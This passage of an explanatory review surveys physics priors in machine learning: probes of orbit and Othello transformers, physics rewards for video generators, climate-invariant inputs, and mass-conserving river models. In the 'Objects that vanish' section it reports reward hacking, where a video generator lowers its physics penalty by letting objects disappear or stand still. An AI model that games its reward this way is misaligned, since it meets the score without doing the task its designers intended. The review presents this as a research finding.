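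They also warn that wrong physics does more damage when it is harder to override, and that a projection can do more harm than a slightly wrong rate of change. In the falling-ball example, if engineers build Earth's gravity into the solver and then train on falls on the Moon, the network can cancel the mistake by learning an upward remainder of 8.2 metres per second squared. If they instead project every output onto Earth's law of free fall, the mistake is introduced after the network, so training on more lunar data cannot remove it.

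## Laws of motion in transformers and video generators

Engineers give a physics-informed network its equation, but most large models get no equation and learn to predict what comes next in long sequences, such as sentences or the recorded positions of a planet. Learning to predict well might still lead them to the underlying law. Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses in the 17th century, and Isaac Newton later explained those ellipses by a force that depends on mass and distance. If a network made the same step from description to explanation by itself, nobody would have to teach it mechanics through extra training signals.

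### The inductive bias probe

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, test whether a trained model has made this step. Their method, the inductive bias probe, tests the model's behavior without examining its weights. It gives the model many small new tasks, each with too few examples to determine every answer, and records how the model answers the undetermined cases.

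The simplest case is a counter that starts at the left end of a line with five positions. The model has already learned to predict the next move (left, right or stay) from the moves so far. For each new task, a program randomly assigns 0 or 1 to every position, labels 100 sequences with the value of the position where each one ends, and fine-tunes the model (trains it a little further) on them. A model that keeps track of the position should give "right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" the same answer in every task, because both leave the counter at position 2.

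Vafa and colleagues repeat this for 100 random tasks and compute two scores. If $\phi(x)$ is the true state after the sequence $x$, and $m_D(x)$ is the model's answer after fine-tuning on the dataset $D$, the scores are

$$R = P\big(m_D(x) = m_D(x') \mid \phi(x) = \phi(x')\big), \qquad D_{\text{diff}} = P\big(m_D(x) \neq m_D(x') \mid \phi(x) \neq \phi(x')\big).$$

Both are needed. A model that always answers 0 has a perfect $R$, but its $D_{\text{diff}}$ is zero.

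For a planet, the state is a list of numbers (masses, relative positions and relative velocities), so two states can be more or less similar. The target in each new task is a random weighted sum of these numbers. The probe compares the model with an oracle, a simple model that receives the true state directly. The tested model should give similar answers to two inputs whenever the oracle does.

### Accurate orbits and a nonsensical force

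Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million weights, the kind of network used in language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems. It learned to predict each planet's next position from earlier positions. On new solar systems, its mean squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming the planet stays where it is. At 100 steps ahead, it was still about 1,000 times smaller.

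In the probe, however, the fine-tuned model often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state. So it had not learned to base its predictions on the Newtonian state.

A more direct test asked for the gravitational force itself. Newton's law says that

$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses and $r$ is the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer to predict the size of this force in thousands of solar systems. They then used symbolic regression, in which a program searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law that the predictions implied. Five samples of solar systems gave five different laws. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, in which the distance doesn't appear at all.

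Vafa and colleagues gave the true state to a very simple predictor, which averages the two most similar known cases. The same search then recovered Newton's law from all five samples, so the search did not cause the failure.

That comparison favours the simple predictor, though, because it receives the masses and the transformer has to infer them. An orbit reveals almost nothing about a planet's mass, since a planet ten times heavier follows nearly the same path. The experiment reduces this problem by including two known forces from every test system in the fine-tuning data, so only the distance changes between the known and predicted cases. Vafa and colleagues also trained a model on pairs of bodies with comparable masses. Its predictions implied $F \propto m_1/e^{r}$, which falls with distance, but exponentially instead of as $1/r^2$. In a separate test on our solar system, they scaled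 the forces so that masses no longer mattered, and the predicted forces were still poor. Missing information about mass therefore can't explain the whole failure.

Experiments with the board game Othello suggest that such models learn just enough to predict the next step. A transformer trained on Othello games chose a legal next move 99.9 per cent of the time. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned models to draw the board, the drawings often contained errors but allowed exactly the right set of next moves. On the probe, the models also confused two different boards more often when both allowed the same moves. Training to predict the next move rewards a network for knowing which moves are legal, which it can know without knowing the whole board. Similarly, a network can predict the next point of an orbit without computing a force.

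A network can score poorly on the probe and still have learned something useful in its first round of training, because the probe tests for only one kind of knowledge. On Othello, a transformer with random initial weights scored about the same as the pretrained one on $R$ and higher on $D_{\text{diff}}$. Yet when both were trained to predict which player had more pieces, the pretrained one reached 95.6 per cent accuracy and the other only 75.4.

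Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro), whose training data included a great deal of physics. They gave each model the positions in five orbits and a few force values, and asked it to fill in the rest. Most results were poor, but the instructions didn't say that the numbers were forces, and newer models have since replaced all three.

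### From ellipses to forces

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the orbit model's failure to its input. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token. The coordinates ran from −50 to 50 astronomical units (one unit is the average distance from the Earth to the Sun), so each bin was about two million kilometres wide. Each token starts with a random list of numbers, so before training the network has no information that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501 and far from bin 6,000.

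The network has to learn this map from data, and it learned only a rough version. Liu and colleagues searched the released model for a direction in its token vectors that matched the true coordinate. The best match had an $R^2$ of 0.86, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relation. A circular orbit plotted through this learned map became four fuzzy clouds of points. A network that places the planet so inaccurately will have trouble computing its distance to the sun, and the force depends on the square of that distance.

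Smaller experiments, on points that swing back and forth along a line, showed how the map depends on the number of bins $V$ and the amount of data $D$:

$$1 - R^2 \approx 0.52\, D^{-1.15}\, V^{1.33}.$$

By this formula, a map with ten times as many bins needs about 14 times as much data to be equally good. The formula comes from small networks with at most 1,024 bins, and in larger experiments the gains from extra data slowed.

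Another solution is to remove the bins and give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Training then minimises the squared distance between the predicted and true positions, which makes the task a regression. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues attribute regression's worse results to accumulating errors. To predict many steps ahead, the network must read its own earlier predictions, which are slightly wrong. It has trained only on exact positions, so small errors grow until the planet falls into the sun or flies away.

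Their remedy is to add random noise to the past positions during training while keeping the target exact, so the network learns to recover from slightly wrong inputs. With a suitable amount of noise, regression predicted better than bins at every data size they tried. Without noise, it could do worse than bins when there was a lot of data, which fits the earlier finding.

Even this improved network didn't rely on forces. Liu and colleagues tested which physical quantities they could estimate from its internal activations with a linear formula. When the network received the last 100 positions, they could estimate the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ of about 0.998, but the $R^2$ for the force was only about 0.9. When it received only the last two positions, the $R^2$ rose to about 0.999 for the force and fell to about 0.9 for the ellipse.

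A short derivation shows why two positions favour forces. If $\mathbf{r}_i$ is the position at step $i$ and $\Delta t$ is the time between steps, then approximately

$$\mathbf{r}_{i+1} = \underbrace{2\mathbf{r}_i - \mathbf{r}_{i-1}}_{\text{straight line}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbf{a}(\mathbf{r}_i)\,\Delta t^2}_{\text{effect of gravity}}.$$

The two positions give the straight-line part of the motion directly, leaving only the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. In Liu and colleagues' units, the path of a planet at distance 1 from the sun bends towards it by 0.04 at each step, and the network needs a way to obtain that number. With 100 positions, it can trace the ellipse and continue it.

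The changes differ in kind, and only some of them are training signals.

| Change | Kind of change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer position bins | Input format | A better map of space from the same data |
| Plain coordinates and a squared-error loss | Input format and training signal | No map to learn, but errors accumulate |
| Noise added to past positions | Training signal | Stable predictions many steps ahead |
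| Two visible positions instead of 100 | Architecture | Forces become readable instead of ellipses |

The last change, which produced the Newtonian network, is a hard constraint because no output can depend on older positions. It also encodes the physical principle that the recent state determines the next one. Two positions are enough in this dataset because every sun has the same mass. In Vafa and colleagues' data, the stars ranged from 0.5 to 5 solar masses, so the same two positions could come with accelerations that differ by a factor of ten. A network would need at least a third position to tell those cases apart.

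It is uncertain whether the Newtonian network would do better in new conditions. Liu and colleagues speculate that it would, arguing that a network which computes forces could handle situations unlike any in its training. Under the training conditions, the long window gave more accurate predictions, because fitting a whole ellipse averages out small errors. The training orbits also stay between 0.1 and 3.6 units from the sun. For a planet at distance 10, the network would have to apply its learned force law where training had not constrained it, which is the same problem physics-informed networks have beyond their collocation points. Finally, even if a force can be read from the network, the network may not use it. Vafa and colleagues designed their probe partly to avoid that ambiguity, and applying it to the two-position network would be a natural next test.

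### Mechanics in generated videos

Video generators face a harder version of the same problem because they must produce pixels rather than coordinates. *PhysMaster* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes them as pixel predictors that imitate specific cases, and cites a 2024 study by Kang and colleagues as part of the evidence that they often break physical laws. *What about gravity in video generation?* (Le, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) cites the same study as evidence that larger models and more data often fail to remove such errors.

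More data of the right kind can still help a lot. Ji and colleagues fine-tuned a generator on simulated videos of falling objects, together with an added network that extracts physical cues from the first frame. The average error in an object's position fell from 0.107 to 0.053. They then generated pairs of videos from the same starting frame and trained both networks to prefer the one closer to the simulation. This lowered the error only to 0.048, so most of the improvement came from training on ordinary examples. The final error was slightly lower on test cases labelled "unseen" (0.046) than on those labelled "seen" (0.050). The unseen cases were evidently no harder, so they provide little evidence about performance in new conditions.

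### Constant acceleration as a reward

Le and colleagues' method, NewtonRewards, adds a law of motion to the training signal. They first fine-tuned the open video generator Open-Sora 1.2 on 50,000 simulated clips of five motions: free fall, horizontal throws, angled throws, sliding down a ramp, and sliding up a ramp. The generator receives a text description and the first four frames, and produces a two-second clip. They then trained it a second time with the new signal.

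In all five motions, the acceleration is constant while the object is in flight or on the ramp, but its value can differ from case to case. For example, with a friction coefficient of 0.06, a sliding object gains about 4.4 metres per second every second on a 30-degree ramp and about 8.2 on a 60-degree ramp. A penalty on any acceleration other than 9.8 would be wrong for both ramps, even though the acceleration on each is constant.

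A video contains no velocities, so the method estimates them. A separate network whose weights stay fixed computes the *optical flow*, the distance and direction that each part of the picture moves from one frame to the next. If $\phi_t$ is the flow at frame $t$, constant acceleration means that the flow changes by the same amount each time, so the residual is

$$r_t = \phi_{t+1} - 2\phi_t + \phi_{t-1}.$$

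For velocities of 1, 2 and 3, the residual is $3 - 4 + 1 = 0$. For 1, 2 and 4, where the acceleration has increased, it is $4 - 4 + 1 = 1$. But velocities of 0, 0 and 0 also give $0 - 0 + 0 = 0$, so an object that stays still satisfies the law, and so does an empty scene.

To prevent this, Le and colleagues add an appearance term. Another fixed network, V-JEPA 2, turns each frame into a list of numbers $\mathbf{z}_t$ that describes its content, and training compares this list with the one for the simulated video of the same scene. The full objective is

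$$L = \lambda_1 \,\|\phi_{t+1} - 2\phi_t + \phi_{t-1}\|^2 \;+\; \lambda_2\,\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \|\mathbf{z}_t^{\text{generated}} - \mathbf{z}_t^{\text{simulated}}\|^2.$$

The second term rises if the object disappears. Le and colleagues call it a mass conservation reward, reasoning that an object that keeps its appearance probably keeps its mass. In practice, the term compares the output with a correct example, so the method is close to the two-term loss for physical equations, although they call both terms rewards.

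### Objects that vanish

Le and colleagues also trained a version without the appearance term, and objects did vanish or nearly stop. The average speed in its videos was 67 per cent lower than before the second round of training. This is an example of *reward hacking*, in which a model learns to score well without doing what the designers intended.

The table compares the versions under the training conditions. "Fine-tuned only" is the model before the second round. PISA is an earlier method, and the version shown rewards a generator for matching the optical flow of the simulated video.

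| Training after fine-tuning | Position error | Velocity error | Acceleration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned only | 0.110 | 0.279 | 3.32 |
| Appearance term only | 0.111 | 0.279 | 3.33 |
| Residual only | 0.106 | 0.274 | 2.53 |
| Both terms (NewtonRewards) | 0.096 | 0.263 | 3.04 |
| PISA, optical flow | 0.104 | 0.280 | 2.72 |

The version in which objects vanish has the lowest acceleration error. One likely reason is how the error is computed. A program tracks the object's centre and calculates its acceleration from three successive frames, which multiplies small wobbles in the tracked position by 256 at 16 frames per second. A nearly still object wobbles less, so it can score better than one that moves correctly but unsteadily. A low acceleration error is therefore weak evidence of correct physics unless the position and velocity errors are also low. NewtonRewards is the best of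 the five on those two measures.

Le and colleagues conclude that matching visual features doesn't make a generator obey the laws of motion. The velocity errors support this conclusion, but the acceleration errors don't, because PISA's flow matching reduced them more than NewtonRewards did.

The full method also made objects move 30 per cent more slowly on average than they did in the fine-tuned model. The vertical residual fell by 55 per cent and the horizontal residual by 62 per cent, but slower motion explains part of this, since reducing every velocity by 30 per cent reduces the residual by 30 per cent and its square by 51 per cent. Without the true average speed for comparison, it's hard to say whether the method corrected motion that was too fast or kept some of the bias towards stillness.

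That pull may have another cause. The constant-acceleration law describes a single moving object, but the method computes the residual over the whole frame. If this means comparing the flow at the same pixel in successive frames, correct motion would also be penalized, and only a still scene would have a residual of zero everywhere. For example, a pixel that a small ball crosses in one frame might have flows of 0, 5 and 0, which gives a residual of −10 even if the ball moves at constant speed.

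### Faster throws, steeper ramps and real falls

To test new conditions, Le and colleagues simulated higher drops, faster throws, steeper ramps and friction up to 25 per cent stronger or weaker. They also tested the generator on 361 real videos of falling objects. Each cell of the table shows the fine-tuned model's error before the arrow and the error with NewtonRewards after it.

| Test | Position error | Velocity error | Acceleration error |
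|---|---|---|---|
| Training conditions | 0.110 → 0.096 | 0.279 → 0.263 | 3.32 → 3.04 |
| Shifted simulations | 0.130 → 0.121 | 0.423 → 0.382 | 6.15 → 5.16 |
| Real falls | 0.172 → 0.170 | 2.45 → 2.39 | 18.42 → 18.17 |

The prior still helped in the shifted simulations, where NewtonRewards reduced the acceleration error by 16 per cent, about twice the percentage reduction under the training conditions. But its error of 5.16 was still far above the 3.32 that the fine-tuned model had under the training conditions without any physics term. The shift added 2.82 to the fine-tuned model's error and 2.11 to that of NewtonRewards, about a quarter less.

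These conditions favoured the prior. Faster throws and steeper ramps change the speed or the size of the acceleration, but the acceleration remains constant, so the prior stays true by design. The obvious exception is when an object lands. Each clip lasts two seconds, and an object dropped from 1.5 metres, the greatest height in the training data, reaches the floor after about 0.55 seconds. If the clip shows the impact, the residual penalises the correct motion at that moment, in both training and testing.

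The shifted comparison also has only one baseline, the fine-tuned model. It leaves out PISA and the versions with a single term, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the law of motion. The appearance term achieved almost nothing by itself under the training conditions, which suggests that the residual mattered, but this could differ under a shift. The shifted results don't include residuals either, so it's unclear whether the remaining errors arose because the videos stopped obeying the law (reach) or because they obeyed it with the wrong speed or starting point (relevance).

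On real videos, the gains were consistent but small. The velocity error fell by 2.4 per cent and the acceleration error by 1.4 per cent. Le and colleagues describe these results as strong transfer from simulation, but the overlap between the generated object and the real one rose from 2.0 to 2.4 per cent of their combined area, so the generated object was usually in the wrong place both before and after. Real falls obey the same law as simulated ones, so most of the error must come from something other than a change in the law, such as unfamiliar objects and backgrounds, or a failure to apply the law to them.

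### Rewards for other kinds of motion

Many ordinary motions do not have constant acceleration. A pendulum speeds up towards the bottom of its swing and then slows down, so velocities of 1, 2 and 1 can be correct even though their residual is −2. A generator trained with this penalty would learn to avoid correct pendulum videos.

*PhysRVG* (2026) covers pendulums and collisions as well as free fall and rolling. It starts from the fact that a rigid body's initial position and velocity determine its later path, given the forces on it. A reward that checks this path would penalise a ball that hangs motionless in mid-air for the whole clip, whereas the constant-acceleration residual does not. However, the reward must contain more knowledge, because each kind of motion follows a different law.

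Human movement has no single equation of this kind. *PhyMotion* (2026) computes its reward from a three-dimensional model of the body, checking for limbs that move inconsistently, unstable contact with the ground or other surroundings, and movements that the forces involved couldn't produce. Like NewtonRewards, it changes the training signal but not the generator's architecture.

All of these rewards rely on measurements made from generated video. Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) warn that such stand-in measurements can introduce biases in *Video Generation Models*, a survey of ways to improve generators after their initial training. For example, the network that estimates optical flow may become less accurate under new conditions, such as materials or lighting that were rare in its training data, even though the law of motion still holds. The generator would then learn to make the estimated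 velocities obey the law, while the real ones could still violate it.

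## Physical constraints tested in other climates, rivers and machines

Researchers can choose a mild change for a simulator test, such as a faster throw, but they can't choose how conditions change outside the laboratory. Climate scientists need predictions for a warmer atmosphere, flood forecasters for floods larger than any in their data, and maintenance engineers for machines under unfamiliar loads. They have variously supplied knowledge of physics by changing the network's inputs, building a physical law into its architecture, and adding a penalty to its loss.

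### Storm clouds in a warmer climate

A climate model divides the atmosphere into boxes about 100 kilometres wide, which is too coarse to represent individual storm clouds. Storms still carry heat and moisture upwards, so the model needs an estimate of their combined effect in each box. A neural network can learn to estimate this effect from more detailed simulations. It receives the temperature and humidity at each height in a column of air, along with a few surface quantities, and predicts how fast the air at each height warms and moistens.

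Neural networks trained on one climate often fail in others. *Climate-Invariant Machine Learning* (Beucler, Gentine and colleagues, 2021) describes a network from 2018 that worked in a climate 1 to 2 degrees warmer than its training climate but made large errors at 4 degrees warmer. The paper's own method builds physical knowledge into the inputs by replacing three of them with quantities whose values stay in nearly the same range as the climate warms.

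The first is specific humidity, the mass of water vapour in a kilogram of air. The maximum amount of vapour that air can contain before it condenses rises almost exponentially with temperature. At sea level this limit is about 14.5 grams at 20 °C and 23.5 grams at 28 °C. Air at 80 per cent of the limit therefore contains 11.6 grams at 20 °C and 18.8 grams at 28 °C, and a network trained on the cooler air has never received the higher value. Dividing specific humidity by the limit gives the relative humidity, which is 0.8 at both temperatures.

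In place of temperature, Beucler and colleagues use the buoyancy of an imagined parcel of air that rises from near the surface without mixing with its surroundings. Buoyancy is the upward push the parcel gets from being lighter than the air around it, and they calculate it at each height. Subtracting the surface warming from every temperature wouldn't work, because temperatures near the tropopause, the top of the layer where storms form, hardly change as the surface warms. Buoyancy is also closely related to whether deep storm clouds develop.

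The third input is the latent heat flux, the rate at which evaporation carries energy from the surface into the air. A standard approximation is

$$\text{LHF} \approx L\,\rho\,C\,U\,(q_{\text{sat}} - q),$$

where $L$ is the energy needed to evaporate a kilogram of water, $\rho$ the air density, $C$ a coefficient, $U$ the wind speed, and the bracket the extra vapour that the air near the surface could still take up. The bracket grows as the climate warms. Dividing by it leaves mostly wind and density, which change much less.

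The prior is that the new inputs relate to the effect of storms in the same way in every climate. A stable range of inputs doesn't guarantee this. For example, replacing every humidity value with 1 would make the range identical in all climates but remove information the network needs. Beucler and colleagues therefore ranked possible transformations by how well networks trained in a cold simulation predicted one that was 4 degrees warmer. They then confirmed the ranking with a simulation another 4 degrees warmer.

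### From 4 degrees colder to 4 degrees warmer

In the main test, a network learned from simulations of an ocean-covered planet with a surface 4 degrees colder than in a reference climate. It was then tested on the same planet with a surface 4 degrees warmer than the reference, or 8 degrees warmer than in training. In the tropics, where surface temperatures were higher than any in training, the mean squared error of a network with ordinary inputs rose about tenfold.

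Switching to relative humidity by itself cut this error by a factor of 5 to 10. Adding buoyancy reduced it further for all four outputs, and the third transformation helped with every output except heating by sunlight. With all three, the error was within about 25 per cent of the error of a network trained in the warm climate.

Beucler and colleagues also report errors for the whole planet. All the models in the table were trained on the cold ocean planet, and the last column gives their errors on an equally cold planet with continents.

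| Model | Cold ocean planet | Warm ocean planet | Cold planet with continents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, ordinary inputs | 287 | 759 | 242 |
| Linear regression, new inputs | 294 | 671 | 245 |
| Neural network, ordinary inputs | 172 | 2,167 | 1,098 |
| Neural network, new inputs | 168 | 422 | 297 |
| Neural network, new inputs and regularisation | 214 | 483 | 224 |

The two networks without regularisation are almost equally good in the cold climate, so their training scores give no warning of the fivefold difference in the warm one. The rise from 168 to 422 also looks worse than it is. The warm climate is harder to predict, and even a network trained there has an error of 363. A fairer measure is the share of the avoidable error that the prior removed:

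$$\frac{E_{\text{ordinary}} - E_{\text{prior}}}{E_{\text{ordinary}} - E_{\text{trained there}}} = \frac{2167 - 422}{2167 - 363} \approx 0.97.$$

Adding continents is a different kind of shift, and the new inputs worked less well for it. They cut the network's error from 1,098 to 297, but plain linear regression did better. The network beat it only when regularised with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, and batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside it. In the opposite direction, from a cold planet with continents to a cold ocean planet, the new inputs raised the error from 247 to 312. The transformations correct for temperature, which isn't the main difference between these planets. Evaporation over land also follows the rule behind the third transformation less closely.

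Networks with the new inputs also did better in about 95 per cent of comparisons when both kinds of network trained on the cold and warm climates together. Both kinds had the same data, so wider training data can't explain the advantage. Beucler and colleagues suggest that networks with ordinary inputs do worse because temperature and humidity at different heights rise and fall together, so these networks can pick up non-causal links between distant heights. In their analysis, the networks with the new inputs relied more on conditions near the height they were predicting.

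All of these tests compare a network's output with a stored simulation. The network never runs inside a climate model, where its errors would change the weather it receives as its next input. The orbit predictors in the previous section went wrong this way when they were given their own earlier predictions as input.

### Exact conservation in the warm climate

In 2020, several of the same researchers tried making a network conserve energy and water. According to Beucler and colleagues, that network obeyed conservation laws to within a computer's rounding error but still made large errors in a warmer climate.

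Conservation fixes only a few totals. The heating of the whole column has to match the energy that enters and leaves it, but the ocean-planet network predicts the heating at each of 30 heights. If there were only two layers, and the correct heating were 70 units in the upper layer and 30 in the lower, a prediction of 20 and 80 would have the right total but be wrong by 50 units in each layer.

In terms of the four premises, conservation was true in the warm climate and the network satisfied it. But the constraint was not relevant, because the warming caused errors in how heat was distributed over the column, and a constraint on the total does not determine that distribution.

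### A river network that keeps count of water

Hydrologists predict the flow of a river from the weather over its catchment, the area of land that drains into it. Their most accurate models include the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which processes weather data one day at a time and carries a set of memory values from each day to the next. Many hydrologists have worried that such a network will fail in extreme floods because it contains no physics.

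Frame, Kratzert and colleagues (2022), in *Deep learning rainfall–runoff predictions of extreme events*, tested this on 498 catchments in the United States. They trained networks only on years whose largest flood had a return period of five years or less, then tested them on years with larger floods. A river has a 20 per cent chance of reaching or exceeding its five-year flood level in any given year.

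They compared an ordinary LSTM with a mass-conserving one that Hoedt and colleagues introduced in 2021. The knowledge enters through the architecture, as a hard constraint. Each memory value $c$ is an amount of water in millimetres, and each day the network computes

$$m_t = R_t\,c_{t-1} + i_t\,x_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot m_t, \qquad c_t = (1 - o_t) \odot m_t.$$

Here $x_t$ is the day's rain or snow, $i_t$ divides it among the stores, $R_t$ moves water between stores, and $o_t$ is the fraction that each store releases. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication store by store. The entries of $i_t$ add up to one, as does each column of $R_t$, so no water appears or disappears. One store, the "trash cell", collects water that never reaches the river, for example because it evaporates.

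For example, suppose the river store contains 20 millimetres and the trash cell 10, and 10 millimetres of rain fall. The network sends 6 to the river store and 4 to the trash cell, so they now hold 26 and 14. If each then releases half, 13 millimetres flow into the river, 7 evaporate, and 13 and 7 remain in the two stores. These amounts add up to 40, the same as the 30 stored at the start plus the 10 that fell.

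Frame and colleagues expected this design to help in extreme floods. After a huge storm, an ordinary LSTM can simply forget some of the water, while the mass-conserving one has to store or release it. In fact the mass-conserving network did worse in the years with large floods, and the difference between the networks was greatest for floods unlike those in training. Both still beat the Sacramento model, a traditional model that tracks soil moisture with a few simple equations. (The journal has attached a corrigendum to the paper, which anyone who needs exact figures should consult.)

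The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of conserving mass, because the mass-conserving network had 64 memory values and the ordinary one 128, and the two also processed rainfall differently. The rarest floods, with return periods above 100 years, came from only 84 combinations of river and year.

The shift was also milder than it sounds, because both networks trained on all the rivers together. A flow that is unprecedented in a dry catchment may resemble flows in the training data from a wet one. The researchers fitted the Sacramento model to each river separately, so it could not draw on data from other rivers. The comparison between the two networks is therefore fairer than the comparison between either network and the Sacramento model.

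Frame and colleagues explain the result by arguing that a constraint can only remove functions from the set a network can represent, so it adds value only if it helps the search for a good function. They define this help broadly, but their argument still understates what a constraint can do. In the falling-ball example, the law of free fall distinguished the right curve from a rival that fitted the measurements equally well.

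### When the measurements do not balance

A network can lose accuracy by conserving water, even though water really is conserved, because the network is given records of rainfall and river flow, and those records contain errors.

Adding up the daily equations gives a limit on what the mass-conserving network can predict:

$$\text{total river flow} \;\le\; \text{water stored at the start} + \text{total recorded rain and snow}.$$

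Suppose 90 millimetres of rain fall in a storm but the rainfall record shows only 60, and the catchment already holds 5. If the river then carries away 70 millimetres, the mass-conserving network can't predict that flow, because it has at most 65 millimetres to release. An ordinary LSTM could learn from earlier storms that this river carries more water than the recorded rainfall and stored water can account for.

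When a record shows too much rain, the trash cell can absorb the excess, but when it shows too little, the network cannot add the missing water. Over a whole year, the network can partly compensate by sending less water to the trash cell, but it has less room to do so in a single storm. The law of conservation holds for the catchment, but the network's version of it is false because it treats recorded rain as the only source of water.

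Beven suggested in 2020 that such imbalances might explain why deep networks beat traditional hydrological models, which also conserve water. Frame, Kratzert and colleagues tested this in their 2023 study, *On strictly enforced mass conservation constraints for modelling the Rainfall-Runoff process*, using two rainfall datasets, Daymet and NLDAS, with different long-term totals. Daymet probably overstates rainfall in the eastern United States. If conserving water causes the traditional models' poor results, a network that conserves water should do about as badly.

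The table shows two of the scores for 530 rivers in ordinary test years. The Nash–Sutcliffe score is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for a model that always predicts the average flow. Mutual information measures how much the predictions reduce uncertainty about the measured flows. The last column divides the difference between the two networks by the difference between the ordinary LSTM and the Sacramento model.

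| Score and rainfall data | Ordinary LSTM | Mass-conserving LSTM | Sacramento model | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash–Sutcliffe, Daymet | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 8% |
| Nash–Sutcliffe, NLDAS | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0% |
| Mutual information, Daymet | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 43% |
| Mutual information, NLDAS | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 40% |

Frame and colleagues conclude that conservation explains only a small part of the gap. The Nash–Sutcliffe scores support this, but by mutual information the share is about two fifths. Rounding makes all four percentages approximate, and the networks also differ in size, but the conclusion still depends on which score is used.

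These figures describe the gap between networks and a traditional model in ordinary years, so they don't explain the result for extreme floods. Neither study measured how much of the mass-conserving network's disadvantage in large floods came from unbalanced records.

The choice of rainfall dataset affected the outcome. With Daymet, the ordinary LSTM did better on a third score, the Kling–Gupta efficiency, for 323 rivers and the mass-conserving one for 208. With NLDAS, which is less biased, the mass-conserving network led by 282 to 249. Conservation therefore did less harm with NLDAS, and by this score it helped slightly.

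The ordinary network gains accuracy by learning the systematic errors in its rainfall data. Those errors may change if a weather service replaces its gauges or changes how it estimates rainfall between them. The learned corrections could then become wrong, while the conservation law would be nearer the truth. Testing this would require training networks on one rainfall dataset and evaluating them on the other.

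Some uses also require conservation, whether or not it improves accuracy. Frame and colleagues give the example of models of the whole Earth over long periods. A model that loses 0.1 per cent of its water each day loses 31 per cent in a year, though the error on any single day is too small to notice.

### Extra water and missing snow

A relaxed version of the mass-conserving LSTM, introduced in 2025, addresses the lopsidedness by letting water enter from sources other than recorded rain and snow. *Advancing Mass-Conserving Deep Learning for Distributed Hydrologic Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the original and relaxed versions from a single total for each catchment to a grid of cells, each with a fast store and a slow store. A separate part of the model carries the released water downstream. Wang, Zhang and colleagues trained both versions on measured river flow alone,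 in a snowy catchment of about 3,700 square kilometres in Colorado.

The networks' flow predictions at the gauges were competitive with those of other models, and their stored water rose and fell much like independent estimates of soil moisture. But they removed much of the snow's water from the system too early, even though the catchment keeps its snow through the winter and releases the water in spring.

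Such a network can conserve water exactly and still move it at the wrong time or to the wrong place, just as the climate network conserved energy but put the heat at the wrong height. In a warmer Colorado, more winter precipitation would fall as rain and the snow would melt sooner. A network that predicts today's flow without storing snow correctly might not predict the resulting change in flow.

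More detailed knowledge about catchments can be true in one region and misleading in another. Farmani, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Aware AI for Rainfall–Runoff Modeling*, start with a single store of water that obeys

$$X_{t+1} = X_t + G^U_t U_t - O_t - L_t,$$

where $X_t$ is the stored water, $U_t$ the rain, $G^U_t$ the fraction of it that enters the store, $O_t$ the flow to the river and $L_t$ evaporation. They then add physical processes to the architecture one at a time and compare the results on 15 catchments in five climate regions of the United States.

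One of these processes is vertical drainage, in which water sinks out of the soil instead of flowing to the river. Adding it greatly improved predictions in dry and snowy catchments but made them worse in rainy ones. Tests on desert rivers would therefore give good evidence for including drainage, but that evidence wouldn't carry over to a rainy region. All the versions conserve water, so conservation doesn't help choose between them.

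### Machines that wear out

Engineers use similar methods to detect faults in machines and predict how long their parts will last. *Physics-Informed Machine Learning in Prognostics and Health Management* (Braun, Raible and Huber, 2026) reviews 212 such studies, about half of them on lithium-ion batteries or bearings. The studies added physical knowledge through simulated training data, the network's architecture, the loss, or a separate physical model that worked alongside the network. In all four groups, they consistently reported better accuracy than conventional methods.

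Most of the evidence Braun and colleagues found for better generalisation comes from in-distribution tests, and studies almost never set out to test out-of-distribution performance.

Xu and Liu (2024) did change the object under test. Their network uses vibrations to find damage in carbon-fibre sheets. The prior knowledge is in the loss, which penalises the network when its estimate of the strain on a sheet fails to rise under a constant load, since fatigue damage accumulates, and when its estimates of stiffness depart from a physical model of damage. Xu and Liu trained the network on sheets with one arrangement of fibre layers. According to the review, it detected damage in other arrangements much better than a standard network did.

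The rule that damage only increases holds for nearly any part that wears out, so engineers can reuse it on different machines. Braun and colleagues point out that it is also a weak constraint. Wear readings of 1, 2 and 3 satisfy it, and so do readings of 1, 5 and 20, although the second part will need replacing much sooner. A specific wear law would distinguish the two cases but is more likely to be wrong for another machine or load, a trade-off designers often face when choosing a prior.

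The review's main warning is that simulated data can include the conditions a network will later be tested on. Suppose engineers have recordings of a bearing at 1,000 to 2,000 revolutions per minute. They add simulated recordings at 1,000 to 4,000, train one network on both sets and another on the real recordings alone, and test both at 3,000. If the first network does better, that doesn't show that it learned to generalise from physics, because its training data included examples at 3,000. To test both networks in new conditions, the engineers would have to test them above 4,000 revolutions per minute or limit the simulation to the range of the real recordings.

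Widening the simulated range is still useful. If the engineers know that the bearing will run at 3,000 revolutions and have an accurate simulator, they should simulate that speed. But the benefit extends only as far as the simulated range. The simulator is not part of the trained network, so nothing makes the network's later predictions obey the physics.

### What a fair test needs

A test of whether a prior helps in new conditions should first state which quantity changes and what range it covers in training and in testing. "New operating conditions" is too vague, because it could mean a speed between two speeds seen in training. Stating the change also lets readers judge in advance whether the prior is relevant. The climate-invariant inputs were designed for a change in temperature, which makes their weaker results over continents easier to interpret.

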